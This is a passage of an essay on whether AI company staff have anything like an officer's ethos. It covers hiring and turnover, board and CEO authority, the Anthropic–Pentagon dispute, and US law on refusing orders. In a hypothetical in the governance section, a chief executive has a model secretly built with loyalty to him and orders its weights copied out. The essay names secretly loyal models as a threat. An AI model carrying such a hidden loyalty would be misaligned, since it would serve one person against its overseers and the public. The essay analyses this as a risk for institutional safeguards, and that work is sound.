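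Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios are a poor guide to loyalty because a company that hires very fast can have a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at Google DeepMind.

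That growth may be a bigger obstacle to a shared ethos than departures. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Even if none of the 940 had left, 82% of the staff would have been there for 21 months or less. A West Point cadet is less than halfway to a commission after 21 months. Each longer-serving employee would have had to teach the company's ways to four or five newcomers while also doing their own job.

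When people do leave, they often go to a competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past 12 months, Nolan reports that 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Founders move too. Lilian Weng recently became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines and then reportedly rejoined OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). An officer who resigns has no rival army to join, so he usually gives up the occupation along with the employer. An AI researcher keeps the occupation, and whatever discipline the old company imposed stops at the door. (Whether moving works as a form of protest is a separate matter.)

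### Socialisation without a profession

One could reply that AI staff acquire an ethos through scientific training, company culture and the AI safety community instead.

Scientific training comes closest to officer training in length. Many researchers hold a doctorate, which takes about as long as West Point and teaches people to report results honestly, accept criticism and publish. Some care a good deal about these norms. In Nolan's account, staff departures from Google DeepMind coincided with tighter rules on publication, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and a former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab found themselves building products for Google. Pay, morale and rivals' shares also mattered, so the publication rules can't explain all the departures. A habit of openness would help against a secret plot, but doctoral training teaches little about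 when to refuse one's own boss. An employer could also override the norm of openness by changing its policy, whereas no general can release an officer from his oath.

Company culture can address refusal directly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate said he had answered honestly that he would not be happy. The question may help select people who would put safety before money, though a less honest candidate can guess the right answer. Financial Express reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, so selection is also becoming more important relative to training on the job. The armed forces, by contrast, develop nearly all their senior people from entry level.

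Cadets learn loyalty to a constitution that their commanders did not write, whereas the chief executive of an AI company can shape its culture himself. Puresource News, a minor website and so not a strong source, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, and describes an hour-long talk that he gives to all staff every two weeks. This may be excellent management, but a culture that the chief executive shapes is a weak check on him. A strong sense of mission could even help him take power if he persuaded staff that the mission required it.

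The AI safety community comes closer to a professional body in this respect. It consists of researchers, nonprofits, online forums and training fellowships concerned about catastrophic harm from AI. It extends across companies, so no chief executive controls it. Its members can damage one another's reputations, and some of them would notice if a friend went quiet. But it admits anyone, can't stop anyone from working in the field, and doesn't reach many of the engineers who run training or manage access to models. Many of its members also work for the companies or hope to.

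By Huntington's criteria, some AI researchers have a sense of responsibility, but as a group they have only the beginnings of corporateness. A licensing body would take years to build, but the safety community could act sooner by publicly agreeing on a short list of things that no member will help to build. A model secretly loyal to its maker should be near the top. The Dieselgate result suggests that the list should describe specific cases rather than general principles, which 84 documents already contain.

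## Whom does an AI researcher serve?

US soldiers swear an oath that states whom they serve. Officers swear under 5 U.S.C. 3331 to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States against all enemies ...", to bear it true faith and allegiance, and to carry out the duties of their office faithfully. Their oath contains no person's name or title. Enlisted soldiers make the same promise to the Constitution under 10 U.S.C. 502, but also promise to obey the President and the officers appointed over them, "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice". German soldiers, by contrast, had to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name from August 1934.

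### Loyalty and obedience

Obedience means doing what a superior orders. Loyalty is a soldier's ultimate obligation, and it explains why he obeys. An American colonel obeys the President because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief. If a President who has lost an election orders him to occupy the Capitol, the colonel can refuse without breaking his oath, because he swore it to the Constitution and not to the President.

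This works because the colonel serves a written Constitution that ranks above his commander. The enlisted oath also puts the Constitution before obedience to orders, and it limits that obedience by law. The commander can't change the Constitution himself, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

Civil servants and members of Congress swear the same oath to the US Constitution as military officers, so an AI researcher could in principle swear it too. But many researchers at American companies are not American, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and people all over the world use the products. The oath would give these researchers a clear principal, though perhaps not one they would accept.

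### The candidates at a company

At least seven parties have some claim on an AI researcher's loyalty: the chief executive, the board, the shareholders, the company's mission, the state, the users and humanity.

The chief executive gives the instructions, but he is the person the ethos is supposed to restrain. The board can dismiss him, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. The state makes laws that bind them all, but in an executive coup the head of government is the plotter. Users most resemble a doctor's patients, though a user may be an army. The company's mission and humanity seem the best counterparts to a constitution, but neither can give an instruction or settle a dispute, and a chief executive planning a power grab could claim to speak for both.

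The companies' legal structures rank some of these parties, though not in the same order:

| Company | Whose interests the directors must serve | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule a board that dismissed the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shareholders, people the company affects and its mission; on safety and security, the mission alone | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation |
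| Anthropic | Shareholders, people the company affects and its stated public benefit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority | Shareholders, if enough of them vote to change the trust's powers |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Page and Brin |
| Meta | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Zuckerberg, who is the chief executive |
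| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | The company and its shareholders | Elon Musk, through his control of its parent, SpaceX | Musk, who is the chief executive |

OpenAI comes closest to naming humanity as its principal. Its 2018 charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the charter is a declaration of principles, and the company's legal duties are set elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors. This power was a limited check on the chief executive, Sam Altman, because when the change took effect nearly all the foundation's directors, including him, also sat on the company's board.

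Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its shareholders now include members of the public.

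OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so humanity, the intended beneficiary, can't sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act on the public's behalf against OpenAI's foundation because it is a charity, but no charity controls Anthropic. A company can also easily drop its public benefit status. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it gave up that status the following year.

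All of these duties fall on directors. A colonel swears a personal oath to the Constitution, while a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic makes no commitment to the mission beyond what is in the employment contract. US law does require employees to be loyal to their employer, but the employer is the company, not the chief executive. That distinction would be useful to an insider if the company could express its interests independently of the people who run it.

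### When the chief executive and the board disagree

Suppose a board discovers that its chief executive has had a small team build a secret loyalty into the company's main model. The directors vote to dismiss him. He tells staff that the vote was invalid and that the directors are acting for a competitor. He asks an engineer to keep his access open and copy the model's weights to a partner's servers. The directors tell the engineer to lock him out.

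Both sides can make a case to the researcher. The directors have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they also have a duty to the public purpose. The chief executive knows the company far better than the directors do, and many of the staff probably joined because of him. The researcher can't check his story about the competitor, and the directors may be unable to explain themselves without revealing what they know.

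Company law gives her a fairly good answer at OpenAI or Anthropic. The board outranks the chief executive, so she should lock him out and let the courts decide whether the vote was valid. Locking him out also does the least damage if she is wrong, because the company can restore his access in a minute but can't retrieve weights that have been copied elsewhere. The same reasoning gives a worse result at Meta, where Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace the directors, and the new board could lawfully order her to let him back in. Company law is a written ranking of authorities, as the Constitution is, but at three of the five companies individuals with controlling votes are at the top. An ethos of loyalty to the company would help those individuals more than it would hinder them.

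Even where a board outranks the chief executive, staff may not defer to it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff sided with him, and he was back within days. The board had formal authority and a duty to humanity, but neither seems to have mattered much to the staff it depended on.

Companies could make the engineer's decision easier by publishing in advance who can cut off a chief executive's access, whose signature is required, and how staff can verify it.

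### When a government demands what the company forbids

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) has tested whether company or state comes first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

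In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

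On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

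Before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

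Hegseth had used two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case. In March, Lin (2026) suspended the government's measures but made clear that the Department could stop using Claude and choose other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. She also found that the statute in her case, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, did not apply. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Department had installed it.

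The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement in wartime. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. The statute in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. The judges also decided that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views.

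MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

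The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Department may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of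 the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### Each side's claim to authority

The government's claim rests on elections. Voters choose the President, the President appoints the Secretary, and the two of them answer for how the country fights. After the September ruling, Michael celebrated that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. Michael's best evidence is a December 2025 meeting where, he says, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call them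 in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that.

Anthropic bases its claim on its freedom to decide what it sells and its knowledge of its product. Amodei accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and denied that Anthropic had ever objected to a particular operation. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude. The majority in Washington, however, put more weight on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model and on tasks that it had refused. The claim is weaker on surveillance law than on reliability. If the law has fallen behind the technology, a democracy normally relies on Congress to update it, and Anthropic has no electoral mandate to act in its place in the meantime.

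These are partly claims to different things. The Department can be the right authority on how to fight a war without being entitled to a particular company's product on the Department's terms. Lin and Henderson both objected mainly to the punishment, and Lin said the Department was free to pick another supplier.

Soldiers' norms, applied unchanged, would have favoured the Department. An officer has to carry out lawful policies that he considers foolish, and "all lawful uses" covers such policies. Anthropic's engineers had no such duty, because they had no commission and their employer had not agreed to the terms. Loyalty to their employer would have led them to the opposite conclusion, but it is also a weak principle. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic, so an engineer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI that week would have had to switch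 sides. Some staff did not follow their employers. The supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) include one from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

AI staff could put the state above the company or the company above the state, but neither ranking protects against every kind of power grab. This is a problem for the transfer argument. If they put the state first, they would help to restrain a chief executive who was building his own hard power, but they would do little to stop a coup from within the executive branch, whose leader gives orders that look lawful. If they put the company first, they could refuse that leader, but their own chief executive could use them more easily. Soldiers avoid this choice because the Constitution ranks above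 both the government of the day and their commanders.

The September ruling also affects what insiders can build. Davidson's main remedy for the loss of soldiers' loyalty was to train military AI to follow the law. If a company trains a model to refuse some orders and the Department has not agreed, the Department can now argue that the company has manipulated its product. The majority was considering refusals of tasks that the Department regards as lawful, and judges might be more lenient toward a model that refused only crimes. But a model trained to refuse crimes will sometimes refuse something lawful by mistake, and a Secretary who wanted the safeguard removed could cite those mistakes. It would be safer for Congress to require such safeguards than for companies to add them on their own.

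### Soldiers have rival masters too

One could object that the comparison makes it look clearer than it is whom soldiers serve. The President, Congress and the courts often disagree, each has a constitutional claim to be right, and the oath doesn't specify which of them a colonel should believe.

Under the Constitution, the President commands soldiers, who presume his orders to be lawful. Congress can correct him by changing the law, and a court can order his officials to stop. At Little Rock, Arkansas, in September 1957, the governor used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school that a federal court had told to admit them. A federal judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the troops. President Eisenhower then took the Arkansas Guard under federal command, and soldiers from the same force that had blocked the students now had orders to protect them. The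 guardsmen didn't need to work out who was right about segregation, because federal authority outranked the governor's. Even so, they had carried out the governor's orders for more than two weeks.

The Constitution was also useful after the 2020 election. On 12 January 2021, six days after rioters broke into the Capitol, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the whole force a memo. They wrote that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on 20 January, and cited the Constitution, the states, the courts and Congress. Trump still disputed the result, but every soldier who read the memo knew whom to obey from noon that day and knew that the others had read it too.

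The objection is stronger when those authorities disagree. If Congress had refused to certify the result, the Joint Chiefs would have had much less to cite, and officers might have split. How clearly soldiers know whom they serve therefore depends partly on other institutions doing their job.

AI staff can use some of the same institutions. Both sides took the Anthropic dispute to the courts, and the judges' decisions bind the company and the Department. But the process has taken nearly nine months so far, and the judges have answered only whether the government may exclude a supplier. They have not said whom the supplier's engineers should obey, because there is no written rule for the judges to apply.

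## When must a soldier refuse an order?

American soldiers, unlike AI engineers, have written rules about when to refuse. They can commit a crime by disobeying a lawful order or by obeying a plainly criminal one. Many orders fall in between, and the law favours obeying them. A leader who takes power gradually will mostly give orders of that kind.

### The double bind

The Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes disobedience mainly through two articles. Article 90 prohibits wilfully disobeying a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Article 92 prohibits violating lawful general orders and regulations, or failing to obey other lawful orders that the soldier knows about.

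Both articles apply only to lawful orders, so a soldier on trial can argue that the order was unlawful. But under the *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019), the rulebook for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and whoever disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. The inference doesn't extend to a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". Under C.A.A.F. (2010), a ruling by the highest military appeals court, a lawful order comes from someone with the authority to give it, tells the soldier to do or not do something specific, and relates to a military duty. A military judge decides whether an order was lawful, usually long after the soldier had to choose.

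A soldier on trial for carrying out an unlawful order can plead that he was following orders. Under the rule reprinted in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who advise troops, this defence fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

The two sets of rules combine like this:

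| The order was | If the soldier obeyed | If the soldier refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | Guilty under Article 90 or 92 |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | Excused, unless he knew | No crime, if the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Plainly criminal | Guilty of whatever crime he carried out | No crime |

A soldier seldom knows whether an order is lawful. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that an order is unlawful, but lawyers would disagree about it. If he refuses, there is a 30% chance that he has committed a crime. If he obeys, he is probably safe from punishment, because an ordinary person would not have known that the order was unlawful. So the law gives him a reason to obey even an order that he thinks is probably unlawful.

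The Army's doctrine is stricter and requires soldiers to disobey unlawful or immoral orders. But the former military lawyer Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that soldiers face no criminal penalty for breaching that duty. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order commits a crime only if the act itself was criminal. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* advises troops to get a doubtful order in writing if they can, to assume that they must comply immediately, and to avoid saying that they refuse unless the order is clearly illegal. This is sensible advice for an individual soldier, but it means that a country can't expect many soldiers to refuse orders early in a coup.

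### How plain must the crime be?

The American test is best known from the case of William Calley, an Army lieutenant whose company killed several hundred unarmed civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai in March 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the company to kill everyone there, but the captain denied it. The judge told the court-martial that such an order was no defence if a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. The court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people.

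On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this test was unfair to a soldier of below-average intelligence, and that he should be excused unless the illegality was obvious to the "commonest understanding". In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction. Judge Robert Quinn wrote that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that he could not kill such people. The lawyers' test would have protected more soldiers, but it would also have allowed them to carry out more criminal orders.

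Israel's "black flag" standard comes from a similar case. On 29 October 1956, on the eve of war with Egypt, the army imposed an early curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border, and a brigade commander reportedly told the border police to shoot anyone who broke it. Many people from the village of Kafr Qasim were at work and had not heard about the curfew. The police killed 48 civilians, many of them as they came home. At the trial, Judge Benjamin Halevy held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order, and may not disobey one merely because they feel it is illegal. They must disobey, however, when illegality waves "like a black flag over the given order", so that anyone can see it without a lawyer.

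Officers in neighbouring villages had received similar orders and held their fire. The court cited this when it rejected a lieutenant's claim that he had no choice. Other people's refusals can therefore be evidence of what was obvious, so early refusers have influence beyond their own units.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets a similar rule, although the United States is not a party to the treaty. A person who committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction under orders can escape responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The article also covers orders from civilian superiors, but an engineer who followed a manager's order would usually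 fail the first condition, because the law seldom obliges an employee to obey.

All three standards arose from cases of mass killing, and they work best in such cases. A bloodless coup, for example, might involve none of the crimes that the international court can try. The punishments were also light in practice. Calley served about three years of a life sentence, mostly under house arrest, and all the men convicted over Kafr Qasim were free by November 1959. In terms of the inequality drawn from Feaver's work, the punishment for obeying a criminal order has been small, so refusal has depended more on the soldier's sense of duty.

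### Refusing together

Article 94 covers mutiny and sedition, both of which can carry the death penalty. Soldiers commit mutiny if they refuse orders together and intend to override lawful military authority. They commit sedition if they join in a revolt meant to overthrow lawful civil authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Mutiny or sedition* (2024), a soldier also commits a crime if he "fails to do his utmost" to prevent and suppress a mutiny or sedition in his presence, or fails to take all reasonable means to tell his superiors about one he has reason to believe is under way.

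This duty helps with the problem Davidson raised, that a loyal minority can win if everyone else does nothing. In a military coup, soldiers who stay in their barracks and wait to see who wins are already breaking the law. Plotters also have to assume that anyone they approach may report them, since a soldier who stays silent could be executed.

Article 94 is much less useful when the head of government is the plotter. A soldier has to report the plot to his superior or commanding officer, who may be the person passing on the plotter's orders. The President's orders also look like lawful authority, so soldiers who refuse them together look like mutineers. If 200 soldiers agree not to deploy and a judge later finds the deployment lawful, they face a far graver charge than one soldier who refuses alone. They could argue that they never intended to override *lawful* authority, but they would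 risk execution if the argument failed. Coordinated refusal would be the most likely to stop a coup, but it is also the most dangerous for soldiers under the law.

An AI company that wanted to borrow from military law could reasonably start with the duty to report. It would need to name someone outside the chief executive's control to receive the reports.

### Shipwrecked survivors

The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which The Orders Project excerpts, gives orders to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of clearly illegal orders that troops must refuse.

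The case stopped being hypothetical in September 2025, when US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. Two men survived the first attack, and a second strike killed them. In November, CNN and the Washington Post reported that Pete Hegseth had given an order to "kill them all". Hegseth denied it. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the mission, had acted lawfully to ensure the boat was destroyed. Maurer argues that if Hegseth gave such an order, it could only have meant giving the survivors no quarter, and that Bradley should have disobeyed it.

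Even this case is less clear to people further down the chain of command. An order to kill two men clinging to wreckage is plainly criminal, but an order to hit the wreck again might not sound criminal to someone who had not seen the men. A superior who wants an illegal act done can often describe it in a way that sounds legal.

The legality of the whole campaign was harder for the people carrying it out to judge. The United States made at least 35 such strikes in 2025, and Maurer reports that most expert commentators thought them illegal. Yet he doubts that a drone operator could have known this from the rules available to him. The order came through the chain of command and concerned a military mission. Its legality depended on the President's constitutional powers, federal murder statutes and treaties, which an ordinary soldier is in no position to assess. The operator would probably have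 a defence if prosecuted. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA officer, said she had heard from serving troops who were worried about their own liability.

### Troops in American cities

A domestic deployment is a doubtful case from the start when its legal authority is disputed. In 2025 Trump put state National Guard units under federal command and sent them to several Democratic-led cities, in some cases against the governor's wishes. Lower courts blocked his attempt to deploy the Guard in Chicago in October. On 23 December the Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, declined to let the deployment go ahead because the government had not identified a law that allowed the military to enforce federal law there.

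A guardsman whom the President ordered to Chicago in October had to go, because the order was not manifestly unlawful. It came from the commander in chief, told him to report to a specific place and concerned a military duty, so on its face it had all three marks of a lawful order. Any doubts he had would have been about whether the conditions in a statute were met, and Supreme Court justices later disagreed about that.

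Refusing an order can be risky even for a soldier who correctly predicts how the Supreme Court would rule on it. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to add United Nations insignia to his uniform for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia that he considered illegal. As *United States v. New* records, the trial judge did not let him challenge President Clinton's legal justification for the mission before the court-martial panel, and the panel convicted him under Article 92.

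The guardsman's position would be weaker still under the Insurrection Act, which lets the President use troops at home whenever he "considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes ordinary law enforcement impracticable, so the judgement is his. The Supreme Court ruled similarly on an earlier militia law in 1827, in the case of Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman who had refused to report during the War of 1812. It held that the President's decision that an emergency existed bound everyone else.

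A guardsman who obeys the order to deploy can still refuse criminal orders once he arrives. If an officer told him to fire into a peaceful crowd, the ordinary-sense test would apply in full. Under the law, then, the President and the courts largely decide whether to send troops, and the soldier is expected to judge his own conduct once deployed.

### What troops understand

The best recent evidence on whether soldiers know these rules comes from a survey of 818 active-duty service members by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which published the first results in August 2025. The survey included an open-ended question about when they would disobey an order. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful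 Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it a "murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

Her caution seems right, since people risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would disobey. Respondents also tended to think of atrocities, above all harming civilians, where the legal duty to refuse is clearest. Their answers show less about how they would treat an order to help a president stay in office. The remaining 20% include people who would obey any order, people who did not know and people who declined to comment, so the result does not mean that a fifth of the armed forces would join a coup. Still, 20% is uncomfortably high compared with Davidson's loyal tenth.

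Maurer describes a survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military, such as the highest-ranking, were the most likely to agree with obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not clearly illegal ones, such as orders to take part in war crimes. This is what the law requires, but it also suggests that a strong military ethos could make soldiers more willing to carry out a harmful order if it was legal.

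He knows of no study of what leads soldiers without legal training to decide that an order is lawful. From his own experience, he suggests that they question an order less when it comes from someone much more senior, when the task is routine, and when they trust the person giving it. A president attempting an executive coup outranks everyone, and may have years to make unusual tasks routine.

### Removing the lawyers

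Under Army doctrine, soldiers should seek legal counsel when it is a complex question whether an order is lawful. Judge advocates, the military's own lawyers, also normally review operations before the orders go out. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* describes this as part of a compact in which troops obey and the chain of command, in return, commits to meaningful processes. Soldiers rely on that compact when they presume that an order is lawful.

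In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the senior judge advocates of the Army and the Air Force, saying they would be "roadblocks". Maurer writes that the boat strikes later went ahead over the objections of senior military lawyers. The head of US Southern Command, which covers the Caribbean, also had reservations and retired early. Drone operators and guardsmen were still supposed to presume that their orders were lawful, although that presumption is less reliable when commanders can overrule or dismiss the people who check whether orders are lawful.

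### The dispute over the video

On 18 November 2025 Slotkin, Senator Mark Kelly and four other Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a 90-second video urging troops and intelligence officers to refuse illegal orders. Trump called it sedition and suggested they should be executed, though his press secretary later said he hadn't meant it. Hegseth pursued Kelly, a retired Navy captain, because he was the only one of the six formally retired from the military and still under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly for having "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension.

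In February a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the six lawmakers. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the measures against Kelly. Rizzo explains in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* that the ruling depended on Kelly's status as a retired service member. The military may punish active-duty members for speech it considers insubordinate, but no federal court had ever applied those limits to retired members.

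The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 7 May. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, describes two of the three judges as openly sceptical of the government. One of them, Nina Pillard, said that the naval academy at Annapolis teaches every cadet what Kelly had said. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, seemed more sympathetic to the government, though she would dissent in Anthropic's favour in September. The court hadn't ruled by mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), a tabloid account that draws on court documents.

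The two sides did not really disagree about the duty to refuse unlawful orders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, the government argued that the video encouraged troops to disobey lawful ones. The lawmakers had not named any particular order, so the video did not help troops tell which ones to refuse. McNamara's study of software engineers gives some reason to expect such a general reminder to have little effect. But the video told millions of people at once that soldiers may refuse, and Singh's account of coups implies that soldiers benefit from knowing their comrades have heard the same message. Leon's ruling protects retired officers who send such messages. Serving officers have much less freedom to do so, although their comrades would probably find the message more convincing coming from them.

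### Lawful orders that entrench a leader

Ghiotto (2024), in *(Un)Lawful Orders*, imagines a president who loses an election and his court challenges, refuses to leave, invokes the Insurrection Act against protesters and decides that his opponent caused the insurgency. If the president ordered SEAL Team 6, a Navy special operations unit, to assassinate the opponent, a soldier who received that order would have to refuse it, because killing a political rival is murder. The soldier would find it harder to decide whether to obey the orders that came before it.

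| Order | Legal position | Must a soldier refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the president's rival | Murder | Yes |
| Obey the former president after his term ends at noon on 20 January | He no longer has authority to give orders | Yes |
| Stand armed at a polling place | A federal crime, unless necessary to repel armed enemies | Yes, if he knows the law or it is plain |
| Patrol opposition-run cities until the day before the election | Depends on a statute and the President's judgement | Probably not |
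| Process the replacement of senior officers with loyalists | Usually lawful | No |

Soldiers must therefore refuse some orders that would help entrench power. For example, Congress has made it a crime for troops to interfere with election officials or with anyone's right to vote, so an order to do so is illegal. These statutes are more useful than general principles because a sergeant who has been taught them can recognize such an order as illegal without having to settle a dispute about democracy.

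Soldiers have no duty to refuse an order that is lawful in itself, even if it clearly helps a leader stay in power. Military judges can treat an order as illegal if its sole purpose is private, but a president can nearly always cite a public purpose, such as preventing crime. Each order is also judged separately, so an officer who sees twenty lawful orders adding up to a takeover has no legal ground for refusing the twentieth.

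Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order as including any order contrary to the Constitution, including its division of powers among the branches of government. He would also make it a crime to obey one. The duty to refuse would then cover more of the orders involved in an executive coup, but privates could be prosecuted over questions on which judges disagree. The military law expert Eugene Fidell argued in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be. A list of specific prohibited acts, modeled on the election crimes, looks safer than a broad definition.

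An officer who objects to a lawful order can advise against it, ask for a different assignment or leave. The head of Southern Command left, which may have signalled his doubts but also let the President nominate his successor.

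## What does the law offer an AI employee who refuses or reports?

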